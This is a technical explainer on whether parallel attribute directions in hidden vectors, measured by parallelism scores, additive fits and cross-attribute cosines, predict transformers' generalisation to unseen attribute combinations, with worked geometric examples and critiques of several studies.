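# Parallel attribute directions in transformers as a predictor of generalisation to unseen combinations

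## What parallel attribute directions are and why they might predict generalisation

A neural network turns each input into vectors, or lists of numbers. Its directions for an attribute are parallel if changing that attribute, say from cube to cylinder, always moves the vector by the same shift, whatever the object's colour or size. Several studies have found this pattern to be stronger in networks that do well on combinations of attributes they weren't trained on, so its strength might predict how well a network generalises to such combinations. Much of the recent work concerns transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models and many image models, though the measure came from neuroscience.

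### Familiar parts in new combinations

In a set of pictures of simple coloured solids, shape and colour are attributes, and cube, cylinder, red and green are their values. A combination has one value for each attribute, such as a red cube. If the training pictures include green cubes and red cylinders but no red cubes, then red cube is a held-out combination, meaning that it never occurs in training although each of its values does. The combinations that do occur make up the training support. Accuracy on the held-out combinations is called out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy.

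A network can fail badly on new combinations of familiar attributes, even when a person would hardly notice that they were new. In *Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization*, del Río, Florea and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on computer-generated scenes of three to ten objects, each paired with a written description in which the model had to fill in missing words. The objects came in three shapes and eight colours, but the training scenes left out cubes and cylinders in certain colours. The model did well for every attribute on familiar combinations, but on held-out combinations its accuracy for shape fell by 99%, to far below the 33% expected from random guessing.

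A model that had failed to learn shape would score near 33%. This one scored lower, probably because it had learned combinations of shape and colour as single units, so that colour became a clue to shape. If no cube in training is red, then a red object that isn't a sphere must be a cylinder. Training doesn't penalise this shortcut because it gives the right answer for every training picture, but it gives the wrong answer for every red cube. More pictures of the same kind don't help, and in this experiment they made held-out accuracy slightly worse. Accuracy for colour fell less, by 44%, probably because a single small patch of the image is enough to identify an object's colour, while identifying its shape takes several patches.

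### Hidden vectors, directions and cosines

A transformer works on tokens, which are small pieces of the input such as image patches, words or parts of words. It first converts each token into a vector and adds numbers that mark the token's position. A series of layers then recomputes each token's vector using information from the other tokens. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden vector. A single picture produces many hidden vectors, so any claim about "the" vector for a red cube has to specify a token and a layer.

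A vector of n numbers is a point in n-dimensional space. Subtracting one point from another gives the arrow between them. When the points represent two inputs that differ in only one attribute, that arrow is a contrast vector. The cosine of the angle between two arrows u and v measures how closely their directions match. It equals their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, u·v / (|u| |v|). It is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 for opposite arrows, whatever their lengths.

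A two-dimensional example shows why parallel attribute directions might predict generalisation. Suppose the red cube is at (2, 1), the red cylinder at (2, 4), the green cube at (5, 1) and the green cylinder at (5, 4). The shift from cube to cylinder is (0, 3) for both colours, so the cosine between the two shifts is 1. A linear probe is a simple classifier that splits the space with a flat boundary. If we train one to tell cubes from cylinders using only the red objects, it will learn something like "cylinder if the second number is above 2.5". This rule also classifies the green objects correctly, even though none were in the training data. If the green cylinder is instead at (8, 1), the green shift is (3, 0), at right angles to the red one, and the same rule labels both green objects as cubes.

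The central argument is that if changing a cube to a cylinder shifts the hidden vector in the same way for every colour, a rule learned on red objects carries over to green ones without further training. *Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks* (Ito, Klinger and colleagues, 2022) describes a new combination as the vector sum of parts that the network already has. If each hidden vector is a colour part plus a shape part, subtracting the red cube from the red cylinder cancels the colour and leaves only the difference between the shapes. A held-out red cube should then lie at red cylinder minus green cylinder plus green cube, which is (2, 4) − (5, 4) + (5, 1) = (2, 1). The idea that hidden vectors are sums of this kind is common in research on the insides of networks, where it is called the Linear Representation Hypothesis.

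### King minus man, and its critics

The same arithmetic made word vectors famous. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) examined the word vectors that an older type of language model learned from 320 million words of broadcast news. King minus man plus woman came out very close to queen. Gender and the change from singular to plural each looked like a fixed shift. They also tested the vectors on 8,000 grammatical questions, such as "good is to better as rough is to what?", taking as the answer the word whose vector had the highest cosine with the computed point. The best set of vectors got almost 40% right, compared with a small fraction of a percent for guessing.

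Using parallelograms to model analogy is an older idea than this. *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026) recounts some of the history and calls the success of word arithmetic "somewhat fragile", which is fair. The usual test excludes the three words in the question from the possible answers. When Linzen (2016) allowed them in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, the nearest word was the starting word 93% of the time, so "scream" plus the shift from "debug" to "debugging" gave "scream". He also tried ignoring the shift and picking the starting word's nearest neighbour, which got 70% of plurals right. Shifting in the opposite direction still got 45%. Much of the test's apparent success therefore came from related words lying close together. Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning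 with Word Vectors*, made a similar criticism and argued against using the vector offset to model linguistic relations at all.

But a bad test doesn't show that the regularity is missing. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, dropped the search for the nearest word and measured the shifts directly, by averaging the cosine between all the shifts that belong to one relation. This average is almost the same as the parallelism score used in later work, and it would be 1 if the shifts were exactly parallel. For a widely used set of word vectors, it was about 0.30 for inflections such as plurals, 0.20 for encyclopedic relations such as country and capital, and 0.03 for relations such as synonyms and antonyms.

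Fournier and colleagues then built fake relations by joining the starting words of one relation to the end words of another. For encyclopedic relations, the fakes had an average cosine of 0.26, higher than the real ones. This happens because countries occupy one region of the space and capitals another, so any arrow from a country to a capital points in roughly the same direction. The arrow from France to Beijing is about as parallel to the others as the arrow from France to Paris. They therefore also measured how well the cosines separate true pairs from shuffled ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Inflections scored 0.85 and encyclopedic relations only 0.56. Some of the regularities are real, but a raw average cosine of 0.2 means very little without the average for shuffled pairs to compare it with.

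The structure also doesn't seem to depend on the particular pairs. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) reports that it persists even after researchers remove from the corpus all the word pairs that make up a relation. The paper proposes that words have underlying yes-or-no attributes, and that these attributes determine which words occur together.

### From monkey neurons to artificial networks

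*The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) introduced the parallelism score. Two monkeys saw one of four images on each trial and had to hold or release a button. Only some correct responses earned a reward. After 50 to 70 trials the rules changed without warning, and the monkeys had to work out which of two sets of rules (the "context") was in force. Four images in two contexts gave eight conditions. The researchers recorded 1,378 neurons from the hippocampus and two regions of the prefrontal cortex, the dorsolateral and the anterior cingulate, and treated the neurons' average firing rates in each condition as a vector.

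They wanted to know both whether a region carries information about the context and whether that information has a form that carries over to new situations. They measured the latter in two ways. For cross-condition generalisation, they trained a linear probe on some of the conditions and tested it on the others, as with the red and green objects above. They also computed the parallelism score, which is the mean cosine between contrast vectors for the same change and needs no probe.

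An ordinary probe trained on examples from every condition could decode most of the 35 ways to split the eight conditions into two groups of four, but very few of these splits passed the cross-condition test. Context and reward passed in all three regions, and the button action passed in the two prefrontal ones. Just after an image appeared, an ordinary probe could decode context from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90% accuracy, while cross-condition generalisation was at chance. When the monkeys made mistakes, cross-condition generalisation for context dropped in all three regions, while ordinary decoding showed no significant change.

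Bernardi and colleagues noted the similarity to the king and queen example. They also tried both measures on a small artificial network that had to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even and whether it was above 4. Of the 35 possible groupings of the digits, the two that the network had to report scored highest on both measures.

Ito and colleagues applied the score to human brain scans and to somewhat larger network experiments. Each task combined one logical, one sensory and one motor rule, giving 64 combinations. Networks that first practised the rules singly or in pairs had higher parallelism scores than networks without that practice, and the score and the accuracy on unseen tasks rose together as the practice went on. This joint rise is limited evidence of a link, since almost any two measures that improve during training will correlate.

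Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, recorded neurons in macaques from their first session with an unfamiliar rule. Early on, the neurons responded to more or less random mixtures of colour, shape and their interaction. With practice, the activity narrowed to the information required by the rule. When new stimuli were introduced, familiar and new conditions came to line up along a shared axis. These results fit about equally well with the geometry making generalisation possible or being a result of it.

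Del Río and colleagues conjecture, drawing on biology, that parallelism is linked to generalisation in transformers, and they report a correlation that supports this.

### Making generalisation possible is not the same as predicting it

The claim that parallel directions make generalisation possible is easily confused with the claim that a parallelism score predicts it. The first is mostly geometry, and the coloured solids show how it works. The second is an empirical claim that, of two trained networks, the one with the higher score will do better on held-out combinations. The first claim makes the second plausible but does not establish it.

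Parallel directions do not guarantee that a rule generalises. If the red objects stay where they were and the green cube is at (5, 4) and the green cylinder at (5, 7), the shift from cube to cylinder is still (0, 3), so the directions are perfectly parallel. But the rule from the red objects labels both green objects as cylinders, because changing from red to green also moves objects along the shape direction. This is why studies also check whether the directions for different attributes are orthogonal. The rule also fails if the green cube is at (5, 3) and the green cylinder at (5, 4). The cosine is still 1, but the green objects are much closer together than the red ones and both lie above the boundary at 2.5, so the rule labels the green cube as a cylinder. Bernardi and colleagues list both problems, along with noise that tilts the probe's boundary, and say only that a high score "usually"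 predicts high cross-condition generalisation.

A more serious worry is that the score may come from familiar combinations alone. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, found orderly, compositional vectors in a wide range of networks. To explain why networks are still so often poor at new combinations, they suggest that a network may build this structure only for the combinations in its training data. They illustrate this with word2vec, a word-vector model that consists of a lookup table with one entry per word. Even if the vectors for king, man, woman and queen form a neat parallelogram, training would not have moved the vector for "queen" to the fourth corner if the word had been missing from the training text, however neat the rest of the table was. A transformer, by contrast, computes the vector for a red cube from parts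 that it also uses for other objects, and McCoy and colleagues leave open whether their explanation extends to transformers. But it does show that a high score on familiar combinations is compatible with failure on new ones.

The original monkey experiment has the same gap. The animals knew all eight conditions well, and some conditions were held out only from the probe's training. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge this. They assume that testing the probe on held-out conditions is a good stand-in for testing the animals on new ones, as long as the new conditions are not too unlike the old. They say that checking this assumption in monkeys would take new and very challenging studies. It is much easier to check in an artificial network, because researchers can train the model without red cubes and then test it on one.

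## Choosing the combinations to withhold and the vectors to compare

Leaving red cubes out of the training data is one way to create held-out combinations, but there are others, and the choice of split largely determines what a good result means. Researchers also have to choose which inputs go into the parallelism score and which of a transformer's hidden vectors will represent each input. Two studies that make these choices differently can measure different things even if they use the same formula.

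### Which combinations to leave out

The weakest rule is that every value must occur somewhere in training, which the definition of a held-out combination already requires. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) trained more than 5,000 image models on splits of varying strictness, and none generalised to values missing from training.

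Splits that follow this rule still differ in how much the held-out combinations share with the training combinations. Camposampiero and colleagues measure this with an index, the minimum number of values that a held-out combination shares with its closest training combination. Suppose that objects vary in size, shape and colour. If only small blue cubes are missing from training, the index is 2, because training still includes small orange cubes. A model that has fused size and shape into a single "small cube" unit can pass this test. If all small cubes, all blue cubes and all small blue objects are missing, the index is 1 and the same model should fail. On some datasets, most models scored close to 100% when the index was 2 or more but struggled when it was 1.

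Another rule is to train on a random share of the combinations, as Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) mostly did in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*. They studied pretrained image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a single vector, and trained linear probes on 10% of the combinations in each dataset. The same 10% can be a very different test from one dataset to the next. Their version of dSprites, which has simple flat shapes, has 180,000 combinations of six attributes. A random tenth of it contains about 180 pictures of even the rarest pair of values, so no pair is missing, and about 99% of the held-out combinations differ from some training combination in only one attribute. PUG-Animal, which has computer-generated animals against various backgrounds, has only nine combinations for each pairing of animal and background,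 so a random tenth leaves out about 39% of the pairings.

Near-duplicates in random splits can also make a model look better than it is. Fircă, Bărbălau and colleagues (2025) showed this for whole categories of object in *Not All Splits Are Equal*. They trained linear probes on some of 1,854 kinds of object to detect attributes such as having four legs, then tested them on the rest. On one encoder, the probes scored 45 points above chance with a random split, but only 32 points above chance when no broad category, such as containers, appeared on both sides. Attribute combinations could have the same problem if the values lie on a scale, because a held-out cube in one shade of blue may have a near-duplicate in training. Del Río and colleagues raised the number of colours from 8 to 216, which puts neighbouring shades closer together and might account for some of the benefit they found.

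A much sparser design starts from one anchor combination, say a small red cube, and adds only the combinations that differ from it in a single attribute. With k attributes of n values each, this gives 1 + k(n − 1) combinations. In dSprites, where the number of values varies by attribute, the design would include 44 of the 180,000 combinations. It tests whether a model can combine changes it has only seen one at a time. Uselis and colleagues use this design in their theorem.

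Del Río and colleagues instead confounded colour with shape, so that colour was a clue to shape during training. In the extreme case, every colour belongs either to cubes or to cylinders. In milder versions, the two shapes share some "common" colours. Increasing the proportion of common colours, while keeping the total number of colours fixed, lowers the normalised mutual information (NMI), which measures how much information colour gives about shape. Spheres come in every colour and act as a control. This split tests whether a model can avoid relying on a misleading clue, and how many counterexamples it needs to do so. A random split usually contains no such clue, so a good result on a random split doesn't imply a good result on this one, or vice versa.

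The split can also affect the geometry. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) reports that wider coverage of combinations makes models' vectors more additive, and that the diversity of the data matters more than the amount. If the models in a study were trained on different sets of combinations, wider coverage could raise both the score and the accuracy, and the two would correlate even if neither influenced the other.

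It also matters what was trained on the split. Del Río and colleagues trained the whole network on it. Uselis and colleagues trained only the probes, on top of encoders that had already learned from huge collections of images, so their held-out combinations are new to the probes but not necessarily to the encoders. The monkey experiment had the same limitation. Uselis and colleagues partly address it for their CLIP encoders, using two datasets that came out after those models and contain many combinations unlikely to have appeared in the models' training captions.

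### One accuracy for each pair of attributes

Camposampiero and colleagues also trained more than 3,600 models on splits that withheld combinations of only two attributes at a time. Some pairs were consistently harder than others, and almost no type of model could handle new combinations of shape and size in any dataset that had both. On dSprites, where this was the only pair they tested, a standard vision transformer got 95% right on familiar combinations and 0% on held-out ones. On Shapes3D, a set of simple solids in a coloured room, the same type of model averaged 75% over ten pairs, and pairs such as object colour and size were much easier than shape and size. The researchers suspect that shape and size are intrinsically hard to separate, but a model with a separate network for each attribute reached 84% on dSprites.

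An average over pairs of attributes depends heavily on which pairs the dataset includes. Each parallelism score also applies to one pair. If a score measures how parallel the shift from cube to cylinder is across colours, it should be compared with accuracy on held-out combinations of shape and colour, because it gives no direct information about shape and size.

Averaging accuracy over the attributes a model has to name causes a similar problem. The eight-colour model of del Río and colleagues got the shape of almost every held-out cube and cylinder wrong, but it was right about their material 87.8% of the time and their size 91.2% of the time. Its mean accuracy over all four attributes was 57.5%, which hides the failure on shape. Uselis and colleagues report a mean of this kind, while Camposampiero and colleagues mainly report the share of answers that get every attribute right, so the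 two papers' figures aren't comparable.

Separate figures also show the pairs on which every model's accuracy is near 0% or near 100%. Models hardly differ on such a pair, so no score can predict differences between them. Uselis and colleagues found that their trend flattened as accuracy approached the maximum.

### Which inputs go into the score

Suppose a network puts the green cube at (5, 1), the green cylinder at (5, 4) and the red cylinder at (2, 4), as in the earlier example, but puts the held-out red cube at (3, 4). A probe with its boundary at 2.5 on the second number will call the red cube a cylinder. The shift from cube to cylinder is (0, 3) for green and (−1, 0) for red, so the cosine between them is 0. The cosine is low and the probe is wrong because the red cube is in the wrong place. If the score includes the red cube, it will agree with held-out accuracy partly because both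 depend on the red cube's position.

Such a score may still help to explain a failure, but it's of little use as a forecast. Computing it requires labelled pictures of red cubes, and anyone who has those can test the model on them directly. A real forecast has to use only familiar combinations.

Del Río and colleagues sampled 3,500 pairs of objects from 1,024 images and matched each pair with another that differed in the attribute under study. For example, they matched a red and a green cube with a red and a green cylinder. They don't say whether the images came from the familiar or held-out part of the split, or whether the matched objects also had the same size and material. In fully confounded data, cubes and cylinders can't be compared this way without using held-out combinations. Each colour appears on only one of the two shapes, so two of the four objects in every matched set are held-out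 combinations.

Uselis and colleagues, too, use the combinations on which they test the probes to compute their score, because they average over every combination in the dataset that has a given value to get that value's vector. They also restrict their additive fit to the directions that the probes use, so the score depends on the same probes whose accuracy it is supposed to predict.

One of their side experiments uses a method that can handle missing combinations. Its pictures are each described by an adjective and a noun, and many of the 6,400 possible pairs have no picture. Simple averages would therefore be lopsided, so they solve a system of linear equations to find one vector for each adjective and each noun. A researcher could do the same with the training combinations alone to get a blind additive fit. The equations have a usable solution only if the training combinations link all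 the values together. If cubes are always red and cylinders always green, no calculation can separate shape from colour. Adding spheres in both colours would make the separation possible.

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Wattenberg and colleagues (2025) made a blind forecast, though with a different measure and a different kind of shift. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fitted the training data equally well. Under one, a string was valid if it had as many opening as closing brackets. The other also required the brackets to be properly nested. Using only familiar strings, they examined the models' attention, which is how strongly each token draws on the others. They then checked which rule each model followed on strings where the two rules disagree. The attention patterns were informative about this, but 23% of the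 attention components that tracked nesting on familiar strings no longer did so reliably on the new ones. Structure found in familiar data can therefore disappear in new data, and a score that includes the new data doesn't test whether the familiar data alone would have supported the forecast.

A compromise is to divide the held-out combinations into two groups, compute the score from one and measure accuracy on the other. The score would then be based partly on unseen combinations, but not on the ones whose accuracy it is used to predict.

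### Which vector stands for an input

The natural choice is the token from which the model produces its answer. Li and colleagues used the marker at the end of each string for this reason. Del Río and colleagues used the vector associated with the attribute, which presumably means the position of the shape word or colour word in the written description. If so, it matters a great deal whether that word was masked. If the word "cube" is visible, the vector starts out as the model's stored vector for "cube", which is the same for every colour. The shift from "cube" to "cylinder" is then perfectly parallel across colours before the network has used the picture. Del Río and colleagues don't state that they masked the word when computing the score, but they describe the vectors in a related analysis as "predicting" shape and colour, which suggests that they did.

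Averaging over tokens can produce the same misleading result in a language model. Before the first layer, the average vectors for "red cube" and "green cube" change in exactly the same way when "cylinder" replaces "cube", so even an untrained model would get a perfect score there.

The choice of layer is harder because early and late layers both have drawbacks. Even if an early layer has ideal geometry, a later one can undo it. For example, if the four objects form the perfect rectangle (2, 1), (2, 4), (5, 1) and (5, 4), and the next layer adds the two numbers, subtracts 8 and replaces anything negative with 0, it outputs 1 for the green cylinder and 0 for the other three objects. That layer has turned "green cylinder" into a single unit, which later layers may rely on. *Compositional Generalization Requires More Than Disentangled Representations* (2025) makes the related argument that cleanly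 separating the attributes at the input or partway through a network is often not enough for OOD generalisation.

Uselis and colleagues avoid this problem by treating everything before the final linear step as part of the encoder, and measuring its output. But a late layer may score well even if the network has memorised each combination separately. Training pushes all familiar cubes towards the same answer, so their shifts to cylinders may line up near the output. Computing the score at every layer would show both effects. The researcher should also choose the layer for the forecast before looking at held-out accuracy, because picking the layer that correlates best afterwards uses the results the score is meant to predict. Del Río and colleagues don't specify which layer they used.

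They don't mention normalisation either. Transformers usually rescale each vector before the next computation, and image encoders such as CLIP typically scale their output to length 1. This changes the angles between contrast vectors. If we scale the four corners of the rectangle to length 1, the cosine between the two shape shifts drops from 1 to 0.94, and the cosine between the red objects' shape shift and the cubes' colour shift goes from 0 to about −0.90. Two dimensions exaggerate the effect, because points on a circle can only move along it. Still, the same model can get different scores before and after normalisation, so the comparison should use the vectors that the next step of the model receives.

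Finally, researchers can compare vectors for single inputs or average them first. Two pictures of red cubes may differ in position, lighting or neighbouring objects, and averaging over many pictures of each combination removes these differences. Averaging also raises cosines simply by reducing noise, and it can hide that a model handles some of the pictures well and others badly. Averaging over contexts as well, such as the colours of the objects, removes the disagreement between shifts that a parallelism score should detect. If the shift from cube to cylinder is (0, 3) for red objects and (3, 0) for green ones, the average shift is (1.5, 1.5), which no longer shows that the two shifts are perpendicular.

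### The smallest design that works

A blind parallelism score needs each contrast to occur in at least two contexts within the training support. The anchor design fails this requirement because every contrast occurs exactly once. An additive fit doesn't help there, because with one vector per combination it has just enough free parameters to match any set of vectors, so R² is 1 whatever the network has learned.

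Two attributes with two values each are also too few. The only possible comparison uses all four combinations, so withholding any of them makes it impossible. It is not enough, either, for every value to occur with two different partners. Suppose that cubes are red or green, cylinders are green or blue, and spheres are blue or red. Every shape has two colours and every colour has two shapes, but no comparison is possible because any two shapes share only one colour.

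The smallest design that works for two attributes has two shapes and three colours. The model trains on red and green cubes, red and green cylinders, and blue cubes, and the blue cylinder is held out. The shift from cube to cylinder can then be compared between red and green. The contexts have to differ in colour, because comparing small red objects with large red ones wouldn't test whether the shift keeps its direction when the colour changes. Two colours give only one cosine, and adding yellow cubes and cylinders to the training data would give three.

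## Computing parallelism, orthogonality and additive fit

Once a researcher has chosen the combinations and the hidden vectors, there are several ways to compute the scores. Parallelism scores in two papers can therefore be different quantities, and different scores can lead to conflicting conclusions about the same network.

A small example shows most of the differences. Suppose a network's hidden vectors have three dimensions, with the red cube at (0, 0, 0), the red cylinder at (2, 0, 0), the green cube at (0, 3, 0) and the green cylinder at (2, 3, 0). The four points form a rectangle. The contrast vector from cube to cylinder is (2, 0, 0) for both colours, and the one from red to green is (0, 3, 0) for both shapes.

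### The basic parallelism score

For two attributes with two values each, the parallelism score is a single cosine. In the rectangle, the score for shape is the cosine between (2, 0, 0) and itself, which is 1. The score for colour is also 1.

If the green cylinder moves to (2, 3, 2) and the other points stay fixed, the shape contrast for green becomes (2, 0, 2), and the shape score falls to 4 / (2 × 2.83) = 0.71. The colour contrast for cylinders becomes (0, 3, 2), and the colour score falls to 9 / (3 × 3.61) = 0.83.

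With more contexts (that is, more settings of the other attributes), there are more contrast vectors to compare. If N contexts give the contrast vectors v₁ to v_N, the score is the mean cosine over all pairs of different contexts:

score = [2 / (N(N − 1))] × Σ cos(vᵢ, vⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j

A single vector sum gives the parallelism score without computing each pair's cosine separately. If S is the sum of the N contrast vectors, each scaled to length 1, then the score is (|S|² − N) / (N(N − 1)), because |S|² contains each vector's product with itself once and each pair's cosine twice.

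The shortcut also shows that the lowest possible score is −1/(N − 1), since |S|² can't be negative. This is −1 for two contexts but only −0.07 for sixteen. A score near zero over many contexts can therefore mean that the shifts point in unrelated directions, or that half of them point one way and half the opposite way. If fifteen shifts agree exactly and the sixteenth is reversed, the score is still 0.75. The reversed shift might belong to the colour that matters, so the individual cosines are worth checking as well as their mean.

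### How three studies compute it

Bernardi and colleagues wanted to treat all 35 splits of their eight conditions alike. For most of these splits, it isn't obvious which condition in one group corresponds to which in the other. They therefore matched the groups in every possible way, which gives 24 matchings. Each matching produces four contrast vectors and six cosines, and the score is the highest mean:

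score = maximum over matchings of (1/6) × Σ cos(vᵢ, vⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j

The number of matchings grows very quickly as conditions are added, but a more serious problem for our purposes is that the maximum score over matchings can hide a failure of parallelism. Suppose the red cube and cylinder stay at (0, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 0), while the green cube is at (1, −1, 0) and the green cylinder at (1, 1, 0). The shift from cube to cylinder is (2, 0, 0) for red and (0, 2, 0) for green, so the cosine is 0. Matching the red cube with the green cylinder and the green cube with the red cylinder instead makes both contrast vectors (1, 1, 0), which gives a score of 1.

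This network has a consistent direction for shape, since the first two numbers add up to 0 for cubes and 2 for cylinders. But a probe trained only on the red objects would put its boundary where the first number is 1, and both green objects lie on that boundary. A test of whether the shape shift stays the same when colour changes should match objects by colour, without taking the maximum.

Ito and colleagues do match contexts this way, and they extend the score to attributes with many values. Their tasks had four logical, four sensory and four motor rules. To compare two logical rules, they take each pair of tasks that differ only in those rules and subtract one task's vector from the other's, which gives sixteen contrast vectors. They average the cosines between these vectors, then average the result over all six pairs of logical rules.

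The paper's printed formula has the wrong denominator. It sums the cosines over all 240 terms with i ≠ j but divides by 16, so perfectly parallel shifts would score 15 instead of 1. Dividing by 240 gives the mean that the text describes.

Averaging over contrasts can also hide a failure. If the shift from cube to cylinder is perfectly consistent but the shifts to spheres are not, the average for shape will be mediocre. If only cubes and cylinders have held-out combinations in the test, the relevant contrast is between those two shapes.

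del Río and colleagues use individual objects instead of averages, and report the mean of one cosine for each of their 3,500 matched sets. They write only that they "substract these pairs", a pair of cubes and a pair of cylinders in the same two colours, which leaves some doubt about which vectors they subtract. Subtracting within each pair gives two shifts from red to green, and the result is a score for colour. Subtracting one pair from the other gives two shifts from cube to cylinder, and a score for shape. Their illustration says that a high score means the network encodes "cubeness" consistently, which fits the score for shape. The two readings aren't interchangeable: with the green cylinder at (2, 3, 2) they give 0.83 and 0.71.

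Individual objects are also noisier than averages, which lowers the score. If objects with the same combination vary randomly around their average, with a mean squared distance of σ², a shift of length d gives an expected cosine of roughly d² / (d² + 2σ²). With σ² = 2, the perfect rectangle would score about 0.5 for shape and 0.69 for colour. The same score therefore means something different for individual objects than for averages.

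Sampling also affects coverage. Eight colours make only 28 pairs, so 3,500 samples cover each pair about 125 times. With 216 colours there are 23,220 pairs, and most are left out of the score. This is enough to estimate a mean, but not to find the particular colours for which the shift breaks down.

### The additive fit

Instead of comparing shifts, we can test directly whether each hidden vector is a sum with one vector for every attribute value. Uselis and colleagues first subtract the overall mean from all the hidden vectors. The vector for "cube" is then the average over all combinations that contain a cube, and likewise for every other value. Adding the vectors for a combination's values gives a prediction of its hidden vector, and the additive fit compares the errors with the total spread:

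R² = 1 − (Σ |actual − predicted|²) / (Σ |actual − mean|²)

With the green cylinder at (2, 3, 2), the overall mean is (1, 1.5, 0.5). Relative to this mean, the vector for "cylinder" is (1, 0, 0.5) and the vector for "green" is (0, 1.5, 0.5). Adding both to the mean predicts (2, 3, 1.5) for the green cylinder, which is 0.5 too low in the third number. The other three predictions are also off by 0.5. The squared errors add up to 1 and the total spread is 16, so R² is 1 − 1/16 ≈ 0.94.

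Adding the raw averages without subtracting the overall mean counts that mean twice. For example, the raw average is (0, 1.5, 0) for cubes and (1, 0, 0) for red objects, so their sum is (1, 1.5, 0), but the red cube is at (0, 0, 0). When combinations are missing, a least-squares fit has to replace the simple averages.

Before computing R², Uselis and colleagues restrict the vectors to the directions that their probes use, then whiten them, which means rescaling them so that no direction dominates. Discarding directions can change the result a lot. If we train a standard probe for shape and another for colour on all four points, with the green cylinder at (2, 3, 2), neither probe uses the third number. Dropping it restores the perfect rectangle, and R² rises from 0.94 to 1. Dropping it is sensible for studying what those probes can read, but other parts of the network may well use it.

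### Why one displacement gives three readings

Moving one point by 2 gave 0.71 for shape, 0.83 for colour and 0.94 for the additive fit. All three numbers measure the same departure from a sum. The difference between the two shape contrasts is (2, 0, 2) − (2, 0, 0) = (0, 0, 2), and the difference between the two colour contrasts is (0, 3, 2) − (0, 3, 0), which is also (0, 0, 2). The two differences are always equal, since both come to

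green cylinder − green cube − red cylinder + red cube

Statisticians call this the interaction, meaning whatever the network adds for a green cylinder beyond the separate effects of its colour and shape.

The scores differ because each measures the interaction against a different quantity. The original shape shift has length 2, so an interaction of length 2 at right angles to it tilts it by 45 degrees, giving a cosine of 0.71. The colour shift has length 3, so the same interaction tilts it by only 34 degrees, giving a cosine of 0.83. The same interaction therefore makes an attribute with a short shift look less parallel than one with a long shift.

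The additive fit pools everything and works with squares. If s and c are the average contrast vectors for shape and colour and e is the interaction, then for four points

R² = (|s|² + |c|²) / (|s|² + |c|² + |e|²/4)

Here R² is (5 + 10) / (5 + 10 + 1). The division by 4 arises because the fit spreads the displacement over all four points. If we keep raising the green cylinder, both parallelism scores fall towards 0, but R² never drops below two-thirds. An additive fit of 0.7 is therefore close to the worst that this displacement can produce with four points, so such figures need a baseline.

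A long shift in one attribute can also keep R² high when the directions for the other attribute are not fully parallel. If we stretch the shape shift from 2 to 20 and still raise the green cylinder by 2, R² is 0.998, but the parallelism score for colour remains 0.83. This is one reason to whiten the vectors before computing R².

The direction of the displacement also matters. If the green cylinder moves by 2 along the shape direction, to (4, 3, 0), the shape contrasts are (2, 0, 0) and (4, 0, 0). Their cosine is 1 despite their different lengths, so a perfect score for shape alone doesn't establish that the shape shift is the same for every colour. But the colour contrasts are now (0, 3, 0) and (2, 3, 0), with a cosine of 0.83. Bernardi and colleagues point out that in such a trapezoid, the score for the other attribute reveals the unequal shifts.

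### Exact parallelism and exact additivity

A perfect additive fit also gives a perfect parallelism score. If each hidden vector is exactly the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector, colour cancels out of every shape contrast and shape out of every colour contrast, so each contrast is the same in every context.

Conversely, if every contrast is the same in all contexts, each combination's vector is an exact sum. We can reach any combination from the red cube by changing one attribute at a time. Each change adds a fixed vector, whatever changes came before it, so the result is the red cube's vector plus one fixed vector for each changed attribute.

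This argument needs the contrasts to be equal, and a cosine of 1 only guarantees that they point the same way. Usually that is enough if it holds for every attribute. Suppose the green shape contrast is λ times the red one, s, and the colour contrast for cylinders is μ times the one for cubes, c. Since both differences equal the interaction,

(λ − 1)s = (μ − 1)c

If s and c point along different lines, the two sides can be equal only if both are zero, so λ and μ are 1 and the contrasts are equal. With more attributes or values, the same argument applies to two attributes and two values of each at a time.

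The exception is a network that puts shape and colour on the same line. If the red cube, red cylinder, green cube and green cylinder are at 0, 1, 2 and 10 on a number line, all the shape and colour contrasts point in the same direction and both parallelism scores are 1, but the four vectors aren't sums of a shape vector and a colour vector.

If colour has no effect on the hidden vector, R² is still 1, but the colour contrasts have length zero, so their cosine is undefined. In practice the contrasts will have a tiny nonzero length and the cosine will measure noise, so it makes sense to report the contrast lengths next to the scores.

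### The cross-attribute cosine

Attribute directions don't have to be orthogonal, even when the representations are exact sums of attribute vectors. If the green cube is at (2, 3, 0) and the green cylinder is at (4, 3, 0), the four points form a slanted parallelogram. The shape contrast is (2, 0, 0) for both colours, and the colour contrast is (2, 3, 0) for both shapes. Both parallelism scores and the additive fit are 1. But changing an object from red to green also moves it by 2 along the shape direction, as far as changing a cube to a cylinder would.

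The cross-attribute cosine detects this. Uselis and colleagues take the vector for each attribute value, subtract the average of the vectors for that attribute, and scale the result to length 1. Let d_a be this direction for value a of one attribute, and d_b the direction for value b of another. If the attributes have n and m values, then

cross-attribute cosine = (1 / nm) × Σ |cos(d_a, d_b)|, summed over all a and b

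This measure is 0 for the rectangle and 0.55 for the parallelogram. It is 0.14 with the green cylinder at (2, 3, 2), so moving the cylinder changes this measure too.

The absolute value is necessary because the directions for cube and cylinder are exact opposites. Without it, the terms would cancel and the mean would be 0 for any two attributes with two values each, however slanted the parallelogram is.

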